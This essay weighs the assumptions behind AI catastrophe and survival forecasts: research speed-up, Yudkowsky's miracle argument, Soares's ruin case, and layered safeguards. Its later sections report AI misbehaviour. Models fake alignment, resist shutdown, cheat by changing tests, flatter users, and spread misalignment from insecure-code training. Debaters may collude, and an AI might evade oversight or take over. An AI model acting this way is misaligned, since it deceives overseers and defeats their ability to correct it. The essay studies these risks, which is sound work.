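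Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps to explain the disagreement. AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while on random internal tasks at AI companies it is a half to a third as long. The author did not see the gap between METR's tasks and internal tasks growing quickly, whereas Naam sees the distance from the forecasts widening every month. Time horizons are also getting harder to measure, because METR's test suite has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. Understanding AI cautioned that an apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact.

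The fifth assumption requires AI to choose which ideas to test, and success on longer tasks doesn't show that it can. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and Mowshowitz writes that companies still need people because people have better ideas and better taste. Lifland and colleagues found that AI typically matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026 in the runs of their model that fit METR's estimate. That result is a model output rather than a measurement, and the scenario requires AI to surpass the best researchers, so the fifth assumption remains open.

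### From faster research to an explosion

The first assumption has held up well. Revenue at the leading AI companies, which pays for their data centres, has overtaken the scenario's forecast, according to a later comment in the Second Thoughts discussion. The second has held for tasks that a computer can check and is less certain elsewhere. The evidence for the third has changed most. In April 2025 nobody had measured a large speed-up of AI research, but by November 2026 there was good evidence of one at Anthropic, though its size is uncertain. The fourth is partly true, since models have gained better ways to reason, but people supplied many of the methods.

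The sixth remains open even to the people who modelled it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work.
- **More labour produces more total research effort.** A speed-up of about two without matching growth in computing power counts against the view that chips impose a tight limit. The limit could still appear later, or the best new algorithms might work only at larger scales.
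- **More effort produces better AI.** The evidence here is slightly stronger than before, since some recent gains came simply because progress was easier to make.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that whether an intelligence explosion would follow "still could go either way". METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than people can handle.

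## Hoping for miracles in alignment

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* also requires assumptions. The company has to catch its AI's deception, shut the AI down while China is close behind, and build a replacement with the aims the company intended. Anyone who counts the miracles in a disaster scenario should also count those needed to avoid the disaster. Yudkowsky did this in 2022 for other people's plans to prevent one.

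### One convenient assumption

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, partly as a joke, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, but he wanted people to keep trying to raise that chance. He measured their progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale, raising the probability from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent, because both roughly double the odds.

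Much of the post consists of questions and answers, and one imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are good arguments that the scheme can't work, but the questioner wants to act as if those arguments are wrong, because if they are right, everyone will die anyway.

Yudkowsky answers that this means planning for an imaginary world. He expects that if people survive, it will be because something unexpectedly went well and somebody with an accurate picture of the situation was ready to use it. The lucky event is unlikely to be the one a planner was hoping for. If there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever." He doubts that people stop at one. When they meet another unpleasant possibility, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it is false as well.

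This is the one-miracle rule applied to plans instead of forecasts, and an example with invented figures shows why it is roughly right. Suppose a research group can choose between two projects. A general project raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point whatever the world is like. A specialised project raises it by 20 points if certain independent assumptions are all true, and does nothing otherwise. Each assumption has a 10 percent probability.

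| Assumptions the project needs | Chance that they all hold | Average gain in survival | Largest gain any such project could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.1 points |

With one assumption, the specialised project is twice as good as the general one. With two, it could match the general project only by turning certain death into certain survival whenever both assumptions held. But the limit of one applies only to improbable assumptions. A project that needed four assumptions at 50 percent each would still gain 1.25 points on average.

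In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the LessWrong user landfish preferred a phrase from card games to "die with dignity". A losing player works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come. Landfish agreed that people shouldn't rely on comforting but unlikely assumptions, but thought they could reasonably work on one thing that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan would probably fail. If survival requires three independent things that each have a 10 percent chance, its probability is 0.1 percent. A group that doubles the chance of one of them doubles the chance of survival, without having to assume that the other two will happen.

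Commenters pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. Someone convinced that only one drastic plan can work may ruin other chances without noticing them. One commenter also remembered Yudkowsky saying that people can make an unlikely assumption "approximately once".

### Nineteen possible miracles

Later in 2022 Akash, an Effective Altruism Forum user, approached the problem from the other end in *Possible miracles*. If people survive, what will have gone right? With some help from a colleague, Akash listed nineteen answers:

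- **New ideas (four items).** The field is attracting more researchers and more kinds of people, and one of them may see something that everyone else has missed.
- **Easier alignment (nine items).** Training may not favour deceptive AIs, for example, or AIs may become easier to interpret as they start to use human concepts. Existing tools may even be enough.
- **More time (five items).** Companies may agree to slow down, better chips may arrive more slowly, or deep learning may fall short of AGI.
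- **Uploads (one item).** Scientists may upload alignment researchers before anyone builds AGI, and run them a thousand times as fast as people. Akash warned that the uploads might take power themselves.

Akash suggests starting from an item and asking which projects would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. The post doesn't do this for every item, but its notes point to several projects. If the missing idea could come from outside the field, somebody should train philosophers and recruit beyond the United States and Britain. If companies might cooperate, somebody should arrange better meetings between leaders in AI safety and leaders in AI development. If company leaders want to deploy AI safely but don't know how, researchers can design tests that a system must pass before release.

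This method fits Yudkowsky's warning if each project relies on only one item. A release test may be useful whether or not deep learning stalls. A project that was useful only if companies cooperated, chips stopped improving, and AIs never learned to deceive would be close to the bottom row of the table.

The length of the list can make readers too optimistic. If each item had an independent 3 percent chance of happening and was enough by itself to save us, the chance that at least one would happen would be 44 percent. But few of the items are enough by themselves. Slower chips would only give people more time to solve the problem, and additional researchers might all fail. The items are also not all independent, since a new kind of AI and the failure of deep learning to reach AGI are nearly the same event.

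Akash was uneasy about the word "miracle" because it can suggest a chance below 1 percent and encourage people to wait and hope. A commenter objected that nobody has a model of AI's future reliable enough for departures from it to count as miracles, so "reasons for hope" would be a better name. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky, who uses the word for cases where his own model turns out to be wrong in a fortunate direction. Readers who give survival a 30 percent chance will find the same events much less surprising. Akash admitted that only someone very pessimistic would call it a miracle if existing tools proved to be enough.

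### Which outcome needs more to go right?

Carlsmith's six premises treat catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. Nate Soares had already objected to that in his review of Carlsmith's report. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he lists about fifteen requirements for survival, in three groups:

- Some way of using early AGI to prevent a disaster must exist, a leading organisation must accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments mustn't get in the way.
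- Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds AGI must care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. Fifteen independent requirements, each with an 86 percent chance of being met, would give about that figure, so he didn't need to call any of them unlikely. But he expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and conceded that the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He said his estimate of survival could never fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he listed.

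Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance that humanity is competent enough to meet each of Soares's fifteen requirements 95 percent of the time, and that otherwise it meets each one half the time. Each requirement then has a 54.5 percent chance of being met, and someone who treated them as independent would put the chance of survival at about one in 9,000. The correct answer is 4.6 percent, more than 400 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which humanity is competent. On this account, the fifteen requirements contain only one miracle, humanity being competent. Soares similarly says that his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. As in his review of Carlsmith, he cited the response to the coronavirus as a reason to doubt that this would happen.

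In the comments, titotal complained that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger answered that human intelligence is poor at science, since evolution never selected for it, and that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that this premise could hold in several ways, since an AI could outperform people through speed, mathematical ability or some other advantage. That is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people at science, but it doesn't show that an early AI could win a conflict with them.

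Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply from the same year, reconstructs their argument as follows. Developers train AI on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Later the AI becomes far more capable and gains options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it. It could pursue any of a huge number of aims, and people would not survive most of them.

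The book compares its forecast to predicting that a lottery ticket will lose or an ice cube will melt. The lottery comparison has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's antiprediction about takeoff speed. Developers choose how to train an AI, so counting possible aims doesn't show how likely each is. Lawfare's review names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

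### Hopeful stories

In "Success without dignity" (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied to the "dignity" argument. He gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if alignment research hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. He thought people who were certain of a takeover had the burden of proof, because a takeover is a fairly specific event.

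Karnofsky's story begins with AI of roughly human ability, which might have no dangerous ambitions. Simple precautions could help, such as training some AIs to report dangers in others, or searching hard for bad behaviour and training it away. If well-behaved AIs greatly outnumbered the rest, they could help people keep the others in check. Karnofsky expected companies and governments to handle this badly, but he observed that a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria, and that most successful projects look messy up close.

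One commenter doubted that luck would be enough, because inventors have rarely foreseen what their technology would do to society. Social media companies, for instance, did little to prevent the harm they might cause.

The 2025 reply to the book gives two more stories. In the first, developers create AIs as trustworthy as the best people alive, and run about 10,000 of them at ten times human speed to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The second requires less trust. Developers start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a person a year, and ask it to build an AI they can trust with two-year projects. That AI then builds another, and so on, so no AI has to align a successor much more intelligent than itself.

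The second story repeats one assumption many times. If each of ten handovers has a 95 percent chance of preserving the AI's good behaviour, the chance that all ten do is 60 percent. According to the reply, however, each generation should be more trustworthy than the last. If the risk of failure starts at 5 percent and halves at each handover, the chance that all ten succeed is 90 percent. If errors build up, that chance is below 60 percent.

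Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this approach in the book. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI until alignment is solved. Commenters likewise accused the reply of assuming what it needed to prove. The reply answers that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher could be collectively smarter than any genius without wanting to take over. It concludes only that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, which is a weaker claim than the book's.

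### The two lists side by side

| | Assumption on the way to ruin | Assumption that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Somebody builds superhuman AI with methods like today's | A ban or a scientific barrier stops everyone |
| Training | An AI that behaved well in training pursues harmful aims once it has new options | It goes on following instructions when it has far more power |
| Research | Nobody finds and uses a better method in time | People, or AIs they can trust, find one, and companies use it |
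| Warnings | People miss the early failures or don't act on them | People notice them and stop in time |
| Conflict | A misaligned AI can defeat everyone else | People and well-behaved AIs can contain it |

On this reading, ruin requires all five assumptions in the middle column, while survival requires only one from the right-hand column. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing the book, assigned the five steps to ruin probabilities of 90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 percent, which multiply to 2.6 percent. He considered himself an optimist and called a risk that high insane.

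Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thought Bentham's Bulldog had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, although Bentham's Bulldog said he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and AI developers may be less careful. Raising the third and fourth figures to 60 and 70 percent for these reasons would give an overall figure of 9 percent. Harms added that ruin could also come from people misusing an obedient AI, a route to which Bentham's Bulldog separately gave 8 percent, or from people gradually losing power to AIs that outcompete them.

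Harms also showed that splitting a forecast into steps can exaggerate the probability of ruin. A forecaster who assigns a modest-sounding 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63 percent chance over the whole period, despite knowing nothing in particular about any of those years.

The risk of ruin can be substantial even if several safeguards must all fail first. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection: a scientific barrier, a worldwide ban, alignment, and oversight that catches dangerous AIs. Any one would be enough to prevent destruction. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is about 6 percent. At 10 percent each the risk is 66 percent, and at 90 percent each it is one in 10,000. The philosophers think 90 percent is unreasonably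 confident because each layer faces serious problems. A ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years while every country had something to gain by breaking it.

Soares's list and theirs can both be right, because each item in the right-hand column has requirements of its own. A better method helps only if somebody finds it in time, recognises that it works and persuades the leading company to use it. Suppose there are three independent routes to survival, each with four requirements that are 70 percent likely. Each route then has a 24 percent chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 56 percent. If survival depended on meeting all twelve requirements, its probability would be 1.4 percent.

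### Do all the safeguards have to work?

Companies often plan to use several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the safeguards fail independently and any one is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single safeguard.

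The example of the ten safeguards can also test the claim that success needs all of them to hold. For a case between the two extremes, suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a problem that defeats all ten, such as an AI that has learned to deceive its overseers. If that problem doesn't occur, each safeguard has an independent 5.3 percent chance of failing, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10 percent.

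| Chance of disaster | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one safeguard is enough | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Every safeguard must hold | 65% | 45% | 10% |

If ten safeguards fail independently, the chance of success depends almost entirely on whether one is enough or all ten are necessary. If they always fail together, the chance is the same either way. A shared cause of failure therefore lowers the chance of success on the optimists' view that one safeguard is enough, and raises it on the pessimists' view that all ten are necessary.

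Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment methods against seven ways of failing to estimate how much the methods' weaknesses overlap. The three methods that are cheapest to add to present training share nearly all their weaknesses. In the first, human raters reward good answers. In the second, another AI grades the answers, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI. All three may fail if an AI pretends to be aligned, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. They could also fail as AI improves, because human raters can't reliably judge an AI whose abilities are far beyond their own, and a sudden jump in ability could leave the supervisor in the other two methods too weak to give good feedback.

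Two other methods overlap less. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive AI but could fail if the debaters secretly cooperate. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a debate or a judge, but an AI that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, a weakness that Dung and Mai find in six of the seven methods. Their comparison is theoretical and they call it exploratory, so it doesn't show which column of the table is closest to the truth, but it does give reasons to reject the first.

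Safeguards can also work against each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies may prevent some disasters but make it easier for a few people to seize power. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effect. A plan that must prevent both dangers can't assume that preventing one makes it more likely to prevent the other.

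### How today's models behave

The training assumption has the most direct evidence, some for it and some against. The 2025 reply cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. Harms replies that some released models have behaved badly, including a version of GPT-4o that became sycophantic after training on human approval. He thinks even the best-behaved models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.

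Betley and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Dung and Mai describe, trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in a wide range of unrelated areas. This result supports the reply's claim that what a model learns in one area can spread far beyond it, but shows that bad behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to patterns inside the models that correspond to "evil" characters the models had learned about from text. This finding mildly supports the research assumption, because developers may be able to find and suppress such patterns.

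Deception matters more because it could defeat many safeguards at once. Dung and Mai cite tentative evidence from 2024 that a capable model may pretend to share its developers' aims. They also cite a 2025 experiment on resistance to shutdown, but consider it unclear whether current training methods will make such resistance a serious problem. These experiments don't establish the probability of the shared failure in the table, but they make it hard to set it at zero.

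One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has also weakened. In 2023 he found it encouraging that the best models learned mostly by imitating text, with very little reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and the model may find ways to earn those rewards by cheating. He guessed that this balance would change, and by 2025, according to Harms, reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check had become one of the main uses of computing power in training.

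For those who hope AI will solve alignment, the findings of 2026 are encouraging about its ability but not its trustworthiness. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can already speed up AI research considerably. But Redwood Research found that models do best on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and alignment research is often neither. A commenter on the 2025 reply noted that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. An automatic check can catch it changing the tests in those tasks, but no such check can establish whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or only better at avoiding supervision.
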